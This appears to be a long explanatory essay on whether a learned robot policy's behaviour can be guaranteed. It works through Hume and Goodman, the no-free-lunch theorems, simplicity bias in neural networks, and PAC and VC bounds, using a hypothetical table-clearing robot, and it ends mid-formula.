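# Whether a robot's learned behaviour can be guaranteed after training on finitely many tasks

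## What it would mean to guarantee a learned robot's behaviour

A learning robot gets its rules of behaviour from examples or practice, whereas a programmer wrote out the rules for older machines. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, wrote that buyers would like a user manual stating that the robot "is guaranteed to behave so-and-so if normal operational conditions are fulfilled", but doubted that anyone could give this guarantee. They argued that programmers and manufacturers may be unable to predict exactly what such a machine will do in the homes and offices where it works, so they asked who is responsible when it causes damage.

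It was easier to guarantee the behaviour of older robots. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robotics into three generations. From the 1950s to the 1970s, robots replayed fixed motions without sensors. From the 1970s to the 2000s, they had sensors and reacted through fixed if-then rules, which an engineer could in principle read and check. Since the 2010s, robots have learned from experience and acted in situations nobody programmed them for. Yang and colleagues caution that purely data-driven methods do not necessarily give reliable behaviour when conditions change. They give the example of a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misclassified the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed put.

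### How a robot learns a policy

A *supervised inductive learner* is a program that infers a general rule from examples paired with correct answers. Marino and Tamburrini give the example of a program that receives correctly labelled pictures of tigers and other things, and must then label new pictures. The learner selects its rule from a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules available to it. For a neural network, this set contains one rule for each setting of the network's numerical weights. Many of these rules may fit the examples equally well, and whatever makes the learner select one over the others is its *inductive bias*.

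The learned rule, which roboticists call a *policy*, maps what the robot senses to what it does. The usual way to obtain one is *behaviour cloning*. People perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while software records the sensor readings paired with the person's actions. Supervised learning then fits a policy to those pairs. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes learning from demonstrations as the dominant paradigm in robot control.

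The largest policies of this sort are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) started with a network already trained on images and text from the web, and trained it to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. About 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as different robots and web data. The robot then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in three homes absent from the training data. In a separate experiment, the team varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. Average performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and with 104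 it roughly matched that of a model trained on data from the test homes.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, a scoring function rates the outcome, and training shifts the policy towards higher scores, so developers don't need to record right answers. Early attempts could wreck a real robot, so developers commonly run them in simulation. *Introducing Helix 02* reports that Figure trained its humanoid robot's balance and posture controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Figure varied the simulated conditions at random so that the controller would also work on real machines.

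### A table-clearing robot and its 1,000 kitchens

Suppose a manufacturer uses demonstrations from 1,000 kitchens to train a robot to clear tables. The number is invented but plausible. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Memo, a home robot from the company Sunday, learns chores such as clearing the table from routines that people recorded with a sensor glove in more than 500 homes.

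An *environment* is everything outside the robot that affects how an attempt goes: the kitchen, the crockery, the people nearby, and their starting positions. A *run* is one complete attempt to clear the table in one environment. The invented robot takes 100 decision steps per run, a number called the *horizon*. At each step the policy receives the current camera images and issues one movement. A real machine needs many more steps. Black and colleagues' robots receive 50 target positions a second, or 15,000 in a five-minute task. A run fails if the robot breaks anything or strikes anyone. A robot that stands still for all 100 steps never fails by this definition, so a guarantee against failure does not guarantee that the table gets cleared.

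Reasoning about kitchens that nobody has visited requires some link between them and the 1,000 in the data, and the standard link is a probability distribution. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) assumes that the training environments are drawn independently from a distribution $D$ over environments. Statisticians call such draws *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and none influences another. The method needs only this sample of environments, so nobody has to be able to write $D$ down.

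This $D$ is the *training distribution*. Customers' kitchens follow a *deployment distribution*, and any difference between the two is *distribution shift*. A manufacturer that recruited its 1,000 households in one city and then sells to farmhouses has created a shift, however good its data. In simulation, the designer chooses the training distribution and can draw as many samples from it as computing power allows, but customers' real kitchens still differ from the simulated ones.

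With these terms one can define the quantity that most guarantees concern. The *failure rate* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$R_D(\pi) = \Pr_{E \sim D}\,[\text{the run of } \pi \text{ in environment } E \text{ fails}].$$

Majumdar and colleagues work with a more general cost between 0 and 1, averaged over environments. If a failed run costs 1 and any other run costs 0, the average cost is the failure rate. The share of runs that fail in the manufacturer's own 1,000 kitchens can differ from this rate, and can even be zero when the rate is not.

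### The four parts of a guarantee

The manual's sentence leaves four things unspecified: what the robot will do, in which situations, how sure the manufacturer is, and what has to be true for the promise to hold.

"So-and-so" stands for the promised behaviour. The promise could be that the robot never strikes a person or that it fails in at most 1% of runs, which are very different promises. "Normal operational conditions" stands for the inputs. Engineers describe these in an *operating domain*, a written list of the conditions under which people are meant to use the robot. This list is hard to write for a learned policy. Agia (2026) reports in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that current vision-language-action models remain highly sensitive to the shape, position and look of objects, to lighting, and to the phrasing of an instruction, and that designers may be unable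 to anticipate the resulting failures. A domain described as "indoor kitchens with a table of ordinary height" could omit a condition that matters, such as the lighting.

*Confidence* is the probability, over random draws of the data, that the computed limit on the failure rate is correct. The failure rate itself is a probability over new kitchens. The manufacturer may by chance have drawn 1,000 unusually easy kitchens, and any limit it computes from them may then be too low. If a hundred manufacturers each drew their own 1,000 kitchens and computed a limit at 95% confidence, one would expect no more than about five of those limits to be wrong, and no manufacturer could tell from its own data whether its limit was one of them.

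A *bound* is a proved upper limit on a failure rate, valid under stated assumptions. A bound of 100% is *vacuous*, meaning that it is correct but gives the buyer no information. Majumdar and colleagues obtained a bound that is far from vacuous for a simulated wheeled vehicle that steers around obstacles. From 1,000 training environments, they derived a guarantee that it would cross at least 87.9% of new environments without a collision. This guarantee fills in all four blanks. The promise is an average rate of safe crossings, and the inputs are new environments from the training distribution. The confidence is a high probability over the draw of the 1,000 training environments. The assumptions include i.i.d. draws and the ability to determine, by simulation or trial, how any candidate policy would perform in each training environment.

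Companies have begun to specify some of the terms of a guarantee themselves. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) proposes a standard called a "Solve", under which a developer states a robot's performance, the scope in which it holds, and how much adaptation the robot needs in each new place. By Sunday's own count, its robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in unfamiliar homes with no adaptation per home, though the declared scope excluded socks and underwear. The 99.1% is a measured success rate, not a guaranteed minimum. Sunday reports a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, about what the textbook formula gives for 785 independent attempts, but garments from one pile share a bed and a lamp, so the attempts may not be independent. The standard also omits the assumption a buyer most needs, that the buyer's home resembles the test homes.

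A rival's results show how much the scope matters. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* says Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The two companies' percentages do not contradict each other, since the chores differ and each company set its own rule for success.

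### Four kinds of guarantee

People who ask for a guarantee often mean the strictest kind, a promise about *every* input, such as that the robot will never strike anyone in any kitchen within its operating domain. Engineers have obtained such promises for moving vehicles by hand-coding an emergency manoeuvre that always succeeds, such as stopping, or by assuming that obstacles are far apart. Majumdar and colleagues, who describe these methods, object that emergency manoeuvres can make a robot extremely conservative and that real surroundings rarely satisfy the geometric assumptions. For example, a robot that must always be able to stop before touching a person could hardly share a table with someone reaching for the same glass.

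A guarantee about the *average* input limits the overall failure rate, but not the failure rate in any particular kitchen. Suppose one kitchen in a hundred has a glass table, which the robot cracks on every run, and the robot never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 1%, so a guarantee of "at most 1%" in the manual would be correct but useless to the household with the glass table.

The robot may also be allowed to *abstain*, meaning it stops and calls a person when a situation looks unfamiliar. The guarantee then limits the probability that the robot goes ahead on its own and fails. A robot that always calls for help would satisfy any such guarantee, so the manufacturer must also state how often it calls.

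Finally, the guarantee can rest on a component other than the policy. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and overrides any that would take the robot out of a set of states known to be safe. The proof then concerns the filter, so nobody needs to understand the policy network, but the guarantee covers only what the filter can measure and calculate. That may include keeping the arm slow whenever a person is near. It probably doesn't include avoiding breaking a teapot, unless the filter has information about which object is the teapot and how much force it withstands.

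For the table-clearing robot, the four kinds fill the blanks in the manual like this:

| Kind of guarantee | Promise | Inputs | Confidence | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | No run fails | All kitchens in the operating domain | No probability involved | The model of the robot and of every permitted kitchen is correct |
| Average input | The failure rate is at most a stated number | New kitchens from the training distribution | Stated, for example 95% | The kitchens in the data are i.i.d. draws, and customers' kitchens follow the same distribution |
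| Average input, with abstention | The robot seldom goes ahead and fails | New kitchens from the training distribution | Stated, for example 95% | The same, and a person answers the call |
| Enforced by another component | The robot stays within a safe set of states | All situations that the filter's model covers | No probability involved, in the simplest case | The model, the sensors and the brakes work as described |

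### The argument of 2006

Marino and Tamburrini, who did not sort guarantees this way, mainly considered probably approximately correct learning. This theory describes when a learner can get as close as one likes to the right rule, with a probability as high as one likes, from random examples and in reasonable computing time. They asked whether a manufacturer could use it to certify a robot, and they also examined the more experimental practice of training a system and then testing it. Their case against the manual's sentence consists of five claims.

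1. **Many problems are not learnable in the theory's sense.** Marino and Tamburrini cite a 1988 result by Pitt and Valiant about rules made of two lists of yes-or-no conditions, where everything on at least one list must hold. Such rules are simple to write down, and yet the class of them fails the theory's test. For several other interesting classes the question was still open in 2006.

2. **Nobody can check the theory's assumptions in practice.** The theory takes for granted that the hypothesis class contains rules arbitrarily close to the correct one. But no one can write out the correct rule for recognising a tiger, so no one can measure how close a candidate comes. The theory also supposes that the training examples contain no mistakes, which is often unrealistic.

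3. **A rare error may be a disastrous one.** The theory limits how often the learner departs from the correct rule. It gives no information about what happens when the learner does, and an engineer needs that information to judge the practical consequences of a robot's actions.

4. **Success in tests rests on the examples being representative.** Developers hold back some examples, test the trained system on them, and take a good result as evidence that it will do well on everything else. The system may nevertheless have *overfitted* the training and test examples alike, matching their peculiarities at the expense of cases outside both sets. That the examples represent the whole problem is a fallible hypothesis, and Marino and Tamburrini think it as hard to justify as the inductive inferences of scientists.

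5. **Manufacturers may therefore be unable to predict exactly what the robot will do.** This holds for its behaviour under normal conditions, in the places where its makers intend it to work.

Two years later, in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) emphasised a point common to the second and fourth claims, that learning from experience succeeds only if certain background hypotheses hold, and that those hypotheses are conjectures. They concluded that this limits people's ability to control learning robots as well as to predict them.

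## Why training data alone cannot fix behaviour on new inputs

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, present his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot prove that observed patterns will continue, because a world in which they stop involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because anyone who argues that patterns will continue since they always have is already assuming that the past is a guide to the future. A manufacturer makes the same assumption when it reasons that a robot that has safely cleared 1,000 tables will safely clear the next one. Testing the robot on another 1,000 tables doesn't remove the assumption, since the manufacturer must still infer from 2,000 tables to the next.

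In 1955 Nelson Goodman added that even if patterns do continue, people still need to know which ones. He invented the word "grue", which, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains, applies to things that are green before some time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined before *t* fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for later emeralds. A robot can face the same problem. Suppose that in all 1,000 training kitchens the dishes stood on place mats, while candles and vases stood on the bare table. The rule "lift dishes and leave everything else" fits all the data, and so does "lift whatever stands on a mat". In the next kitchen a lit candle stands on a mat, and a robot that learned the mat rule picks it up. The manufacturer could add kitchens with candles on mats, but rules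 about the tablecloth or the time of day might still fit the enlarged data. Similarly, *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) points out that ruling out "grue" alone does not solve Goodman's riddle.

### Counting the possible answers

The *no-free-lunch theorems* express this worry mathematically. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain them with an example about bowls of oatmeal, and the same counting works for tableware. Suppose the robot senses only three yes/no facts about an object: whether it stands on a mat, whether it is breakable and whether it is full. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. The training examples label six of them "lift" or "leave". The other two have no label because the demonstrators never met an object that was both breakable and full, such as a full wine glass. In the six labelled cases, they lifted the objects that stood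 on a mat and left the rest.

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight inputs, and the six examples rule out all but four. These four differ only in what the robot should do with a full wine glass on a mat and a full wine glass off it. Two learners would score as follows:

| Correct actions for the full wine glass | Learner A: lift on a mat, leave off it | Learner B: leave in both cases |
|---|---|---|
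| Lift on a mat, lift off it | 1 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| Lift on a mat, leave off it | 2 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Leave on a mat, lift off it | 0 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Leave on a mat, leave off it | 1 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |

Each learner gets both new cases right under one labelling, one right under two others, and neither right under the fourth. The same holds for any other learner, however well it analysed the six examples, because its pair of answers must match exactly one of the four rows. Averaged over the four labellings, every learner gets half of the new cases right, the same as it would by tossing a coin.

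*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the rules that fit the data in a problem of any size. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible actions and labels for $m$ of the inputs, $k^{n-m}$ rules fit. For any unlabelled input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules prescribe each action, so the actions tie. More data break the tie only for the inputs they contain, and a robot's data contain very few of its possible inputs. Even a camera with only 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, could produce 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, about 10³⁰. One 100-step run in each of 1,000 kitchens would label at most 100,000 of them.

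### Wolpert's theorem and the sceptical argument

David Wolpert published the general result in the 1990s. It concerns *off-training-set error*, the probability that a learned rule gives the wrong answer on an input that does not appear among the training examples. For problems with two possible answers, the theorem is

$$\mathbf{E}_{W\sim\mathcal{U},\;S\sim W^n}\left[L_{W\setminus S}(A(S))\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

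Here $W$ is a possible world, a probability distribution over inputs and their correct answers. $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples drawn from $W$, where $n$ is smaller than the number of possible inputs. $A(S)$ is the rule that learner $A$ produces from $S$, and $L_{W\setminus S}$ is that rule's off-training-set error. $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over possible worlds. Averaged over $\mathcal{U}$, every learner is wrong on half of the new inputs.

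This also affects cross-validation, a common procedure in which developers train several candidate policies, test each on examples held back from training, and keep the best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares it with the opposite procedure, which keeps the candidate with the worst test results. If one weights each win by its size, the opposite procedure wins in as many possible worlds as cross-validation does. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to construct a world in which the opposite procedure wins, and that no scientist would prefer it.

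A sceptic can build the following argument on the theorem.

1. The training examples are consistent with every possible labelling of the inputs outside them.
2. All of these labellings count equally.
3. If they count equally, every learner does no better than a coin toss on new inputs, on average.
4. So nobody has grounds to expect a trained robot to act correctly on new inputs.

The wine-glass count shows that the training data are consistent with every labelling of the new inputs. Wolpert proved that if all these labellings have equal weight, any learner does no better on average than a coin toss on those inputs. The argument therefore depends on whether all labellings should have equal weight.

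Giving all 256 labellings the same probability is a strong claim about the world, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. It is the same as supposing that a fair coin toss settled the correct action for each of the eight inputs. Plates and plastic cups would then provide no information about wine glasses, and the probability that "lift" is correct for a full wine glass would stay at one half however many other objects the robot saw. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 described equal weighting as the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". By starting from equal weights, the sceptic has therefore assumed what the argument was meant to prove.

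Wolpert anticipated this complaint in 1996. He replied that unequal weights on learning problems could favour a bad learner as easily as a good one, so developers who trust an algorithm must show that the real world's weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify his own weights before he can demand this of others. They also see little reason to think that any probability distribution governs which learning problems the universe produces.

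They seem right that the premise of equal weights has no support. But rejecting it doesn't give the manufacturer a better premise, and neither does a good record on earlier tasks by itself. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same count applies to tasks: whatever tasks a learner has already mastered, every possible next task is consistent with that record. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution, in which creatures survive each day only if they respond correctly to that day's input. If the first generation contains every possible pattern of response in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the next new input. They can do better than chance only if some patterns were already more common in the first generation.

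Wolpert now puts little weight on the uniform distribution. In his 2020 chapter he writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating it, and that he uses it as a tool for comparing algorithms. His main lesson is that a learner's expected error depends on how well the learner is "aligned" with the world. The expected error is the sum of the learner's error under each possible labelling multiplied by the probability of that labelling given the data. Learner A's errors, in the order of the table, are ½, 0, 1 and ½. If each labelling has probability ¼, its expected error is ½. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, its expected error falls to 0.2, while a learner that always gives the opposite answers has an expected error of 0.8. These probabilities depend only on the world and the data, so studying the program alone cannot establish that it will do well.

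Some no-free-lunch results need no weights. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Belot shows that any method fails on uncountably many sequences and succeeds on only countably many, meaning that the successes could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is because once a method has stopped making mistakes, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it masters therefore corresponds to some finite opening stretch, and all the finite stretches can be numbered. Belot also proves that no method dominates all its rivals. Some of his results give a rival that succeeds in strictly more situations, and others give an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the original method fails.

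Belot also relaxes the test, letting the learner keep making mistakes as long as their share shrinks to zero. A method can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a *meagre* set, which topologists regard as negligible. His results rule out a method that works in every possible world, and the objection to equal weights doesn't apply to them. But they don't show that failure is likely, because a meagre set can still have probability one, even when fair coin tosses generate the digits. They also don't rule out a method that works in actual kitchens, which is what a manufacturer needs.

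### What a hypothesis class adds

All these theorems concern programs that produce a rule from data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods differ because they also take a hypothesis class as input. One such method, *empirical risk minimisation*, selects from the class the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. By choosing the class, the user explicitly supplies the inductive bias.

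In the wine-glass case, suppose the class contains only rules that depend on at most one of the three features. There are eight such rules: always lift, always leave, and for each feature, lift when it is present or lift when it is absent. Only "lift whatever stands on a mat" agrees with all six examples. The learner must therefore lift the full wine glass on a mat and leave the one off it, and both answers are certain to be right if the correct rule belongs to the class. But suppose the household wants the robot to leave both glasses, because a full wine glass is likely to spill and shatter. The correct rule then depends on more than one feature, so it is outside the class, and the robot wrongly lifts the glass on the mat.

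Real examples are seldom as tidy as these six, and learning theory usually gives probabilistic guarantees rather than certain ones. If the examples are i.i.d. and the class of rules is not too rich, empirical risk minimisation probably finds a rule nearly as good as the best in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that, under the same conditions, a method that selects the rule with the *most* mistakes on the examples will choose one close to the worst in the class. So methods are not all equally justified, even when they choose from the same class.

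The user still has to choose the class, and making it small is not enough. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with rules that turn one number between 0 and 18 into another, using arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule $f_1(x)=x$ fits these examples and predicts that 0 goes to 0. The rule $f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ also fits them, but predicts that 0 goes to 9. Each rule belongs to its own class of only 361 rules. Because most people already prefer rules like $f_1$, they would say that somebody tailored the class containing $f_2$ to the data.

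Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their justification is only relative. Anyone who defends a hypothesis class by citing earlier findings must also defend the assumptions behind those findings, and so on back to Hume's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find some relief in the philosopher Elliott Sober's observation that although every inference from experience needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that all such inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. This narrows the manufacturer's task to defending particular claims, for example that a dish's weight and material determine how firmly the robot may grip it, and engineers know how to investigate claims like that.

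### Do neural networks favour the right rules?

A neural network's hypothesis class does little to determine its behaviour on new inputs, because it excludes so few rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly. A network that flexible can presumably represent both the dish rule and the mat rule, along with a vast number of others. Its inductive bias must therefore be mainly a preference among the rules that fit the training data. Nobody wrote this preference down, and it comes from the network's architecture and training procedure.

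Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this preference is for simple rules and that real-world data are mostly simple too. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Almost all random strings are complex in this sense, since at most about one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Weighting all labellings equally therefore amounts to assuming that the data have almost no structure. For most of the real data sets they tried, Goldblum and colleagues found that trained networks could compress the labels far below the length expected of random labels.

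Several experiments suggest that neural networks share this bias towards simplicity. In one, researchers rearranged tables of data on matters such as advertising clicks and airline delays into the form of pictures, and a small network of a type designed for images still learned to classify them well. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas. Even versions of GPT-2 with random weights, which had seen no data, mostly produced simple sequences. Earlier, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested a small network with seven yes/no inputs that could express almost every possible rule. When its weights were set at random, the rules that came up often were all simple. Trained networks also made more errors on new inputs when the correct rule was more complex.

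This is good evidence that equal weighting describes neither real data nor neural networks, but it gives less support to a guarantee for a robot. The experiments used images, tables and sequences of symbols, and a preference for simplicity helps only where the correct rule is simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the preference breaks down under some settings that developers don't typically use. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a learning problem that suits a network badly from inputs unlike the training data, and their argument covers only the first.

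Classical learning theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a *class* of rules to performance on new inputs. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the *individual* rule that the network selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. Some proofs cover individual networks, but they give useful numbers only if the rules that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite Teney and others (2025), who argue that the preference for simplicity "is not universally useful".

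A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, as Goodman had already argued. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) restates the point with "bleen", the counterpart of "grue". For people who grew up with these words, "all emeralds are green" becomes the complicated claim that emeralds are grue until a certain date and bleen afterwards. A network's "language" is its architecture and its pixels, and in that language a mat with straight edges may be easier to describe than the category of dishes. The robot could then learn the mat rule *because* it favours simple rules.

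*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to take this possibility seriously. It models training as a trade-off between keeping a rule short and predicting the data well. More data can rule out a trivial shortcut such as the mat, but under other conditions *less* data keeps a network from relying on complicated and unreliable cues. Networks behaved as the theory predicts on a partly artificial benchmark. So a manufacturer can't assume that training in more kitchens will always move the policy towards the intended rule.

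Ebtekar and colleagues hope to close the gap with Solomonoff induction, a method that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. They measure length relative to the information the learner already has, and prove that a rival method can predict better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also objects that any method of prediction favours simplicity under *some* way of measuring length. On this view, identifying the bias of neural networks is only a starting point, because someone must still explain why that bias suits the problem.

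### Assumptions as conjectures

Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini, in *Machine Learning from Examples*, deny that learning machines make justified inductive inferences. They examined simple robots that acquire new links between sensing and movement, and concluded that even these embody crucial assumptions about their surroundings. In their view, the robots haven't solved the problem of induction, and engineers now face it as the question of whether it is reasonable to believe predictions that rest on those assumptions. Datteri and colleagues reach the same verdict on ID3, a program that builds a tree of questions from labelled examples. Developers can prune such trees to reduce overfitting, but both the learning and the pruning rely on the fallible hypothesis, also identified by Marino and Tamburrini, that the examples are representative.

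They propose to describe learning as deduction combined with trial and error. The machine adopts a general hypothesis by default, retracts it when experience contradicts it, and then looks for better background assumptions. On this account, the claim that the world is simple is also a conjecture. Even if Goldblum and colleagues have shown that it fits many data sets, extending it from those data sets to the next kitchen is itself an induction. This account seems correct, but trial and error is a poor basis for a guarantee made in advance, because the robot would retract the mat rule only after it had picked up a burning candle.

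The sceptical argument shows only that nobody can guarantee how a learned policy will behave on new inputs without assuming something about the world. Guarantees that depend on an assumption are still possible. A manufacturer can state its assumption, look for evidence against it, and sometimes take steps to make it true. If it chose its 1,000 kitchens by lottery from a list of all its customers, the i.i.d. assumption would nearly hold for the homes on that list, whether or not the correct rule is simple. The manufacturer could then use learning theory to calculate an upper limit on the share of those homes in which the robot fails, but not to identify them.

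Wolpert objects that results of this sort run "backwards". They fix the correct labelling and average over possible data sets, whereas a manufacturer knows its data but not the correct labelling. His objection limits what a buyer may conclude from one particular data set, but it does not affect the procedure's reliability over many data sets, which is all that a stated confidence describes.

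## What a learning-theory bound promises

Learning theorists judge a training procedure by how reliably it gives good results over many possible data sets. Their standard definition of success is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In its original form, a target rule $f$ gives the correct answer for every input, and the learner knows only that $f$ belongs to some class $C$. The learner receives a sample $S$ of $n$ inputs drawn independently from a distribution $D$, each with its correct answer, and returns a rule $h_S$. It learns $C$ if, for every $f$ in $C$, every $D$, and every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some number of examples is enough to ensure that

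$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim D}[h_S(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is the error rate, the chance that the learned rule gives a wrong answer for a new input. The outer probability is the confidence, the chance that the sample leads to a rule with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula means that, with probability at least 99%, the examples lead to a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of new inputs. The 99% refers to the draw of the examples, not to the robot's chance of handling the next kitchen correctly.

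Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition allows both a small error rate $\varepsilon$ and a small probability of failure $\delta$. Demanding zero error is unreasonable because a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out mistakes in very rare cases. The probability of failure allows for an unlucky sample. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, adds that an *efficient* PAC learner must run in time at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

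For the table-clearing robot, each input is a kitchen and each error is a failed run, so the inner probability is the failure rate.

### From one policy to a thousand

Suppose first that the manufacturer has a single policy, fixed before anyone visits the 1,000 kitchens, and tries it once in each. Write $R$ for its true failure rate and $\hat R$ for the share of the $n$ runs that fail. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average of independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value:

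$$\Pr\big[|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n=1{,}000$ gives $\varepsilon\approx 0.043$. If the policy fails in 2% of the kitchens, the manufacturer can state with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is at most 6.3%.

This calculation does not work if the manufacturer chooses the policy after seeing the results. Suppose it tries 1,000 policies, each of which truly fails in 10% of kitchens, and their failures are unrelated. By luck alone, the best of them will probably fail in only about 70 of the 1,000 kitchens. If the manufacturer selects that policy and reports a 7% failure rate, it understates the true rate, which is still 10%.

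The *union bound* corrects for this. It is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If the hypothesis class $H$ contains $|H|$ policies, the probability that the observed rate is misleading by $\varepsilon$ or more for *any* of them is at most $|H|\cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with confidence $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ in $H$ satisfies

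$$R(\pi)\le\hat R(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality holds for all the policies at once, so it holds for whichever one the manufacturer selects, regardless of the selection method. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 kitchens and 95% confidence, $\ln|H|$ is about 6.9 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ about 3.7. Their sum divided by 2,000 is 0.0053, and the square root of that is 0.073. The manufacturer must add 7.3 percentage points to the observed failure rate.

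The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a thousandfold increase loosens it only slightly. Neural networks are still a problem because the number of candidates is so large. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22 million.

| Candidate policies | Points added with 1,000 kitchens | Kitchens needed to add only 10 points |
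|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 185 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 530 |
| 1 million | 9.4 | 876 |
| All settings of a million 32-bit parameters | More than 10,000 (vacuous) | About 1.1 billion |

The bound is stronger if some candidate never fails in the data. A policy with a failure rate above $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ kitchens without a failure with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any candidate that never fails in the data has a failure rate of at most $(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, or about 1% for 1,000 candidates and 1,000 kitchens.

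The manufacturer can easily misapply these formulas in two ways. One is to count each decision step as an example. The 100 steps of a run all take place in the same kitchen, so 1,000 kitchens give only $n = 1{,}000$ independent draws. The other is to estimate $\hat R$, the share of runs in which the candidate itself fails, from recordings of people clearing tables. Those recordings don't show what a different policy would have broken, so the manufacturer has to run each candidate in each kitchen or in a faithful simulation of it.

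### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Many simple classes are infinite. One example is the class of rules "slow the arm if a person is nearer than $t$ centimetres", with one rule for each number $t$. Here $\ln|H|$ is infinite, so the bound is useless. But if the nearest person stands at a different distance in each of the 1,000 kitchens, these rules produce only 1,001 different patterns of slowing and not slowing. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that a bound can in effect use the number of patterns instead of the number of rules.

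The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the distance rules it is 1, because choosing $t$ can give either answer for a single distance, but no value of $t$ slows the arm for the farther of two people without also slowing it for the nearer. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is 3. The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

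A class with VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ patterns on $n$ inputs when $n\ge d$, which for large $n$ is far fewer than the $2^n$ conceivable ones. One version of the resulting bound, due to Vapnik, adds roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2n/d)+1)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

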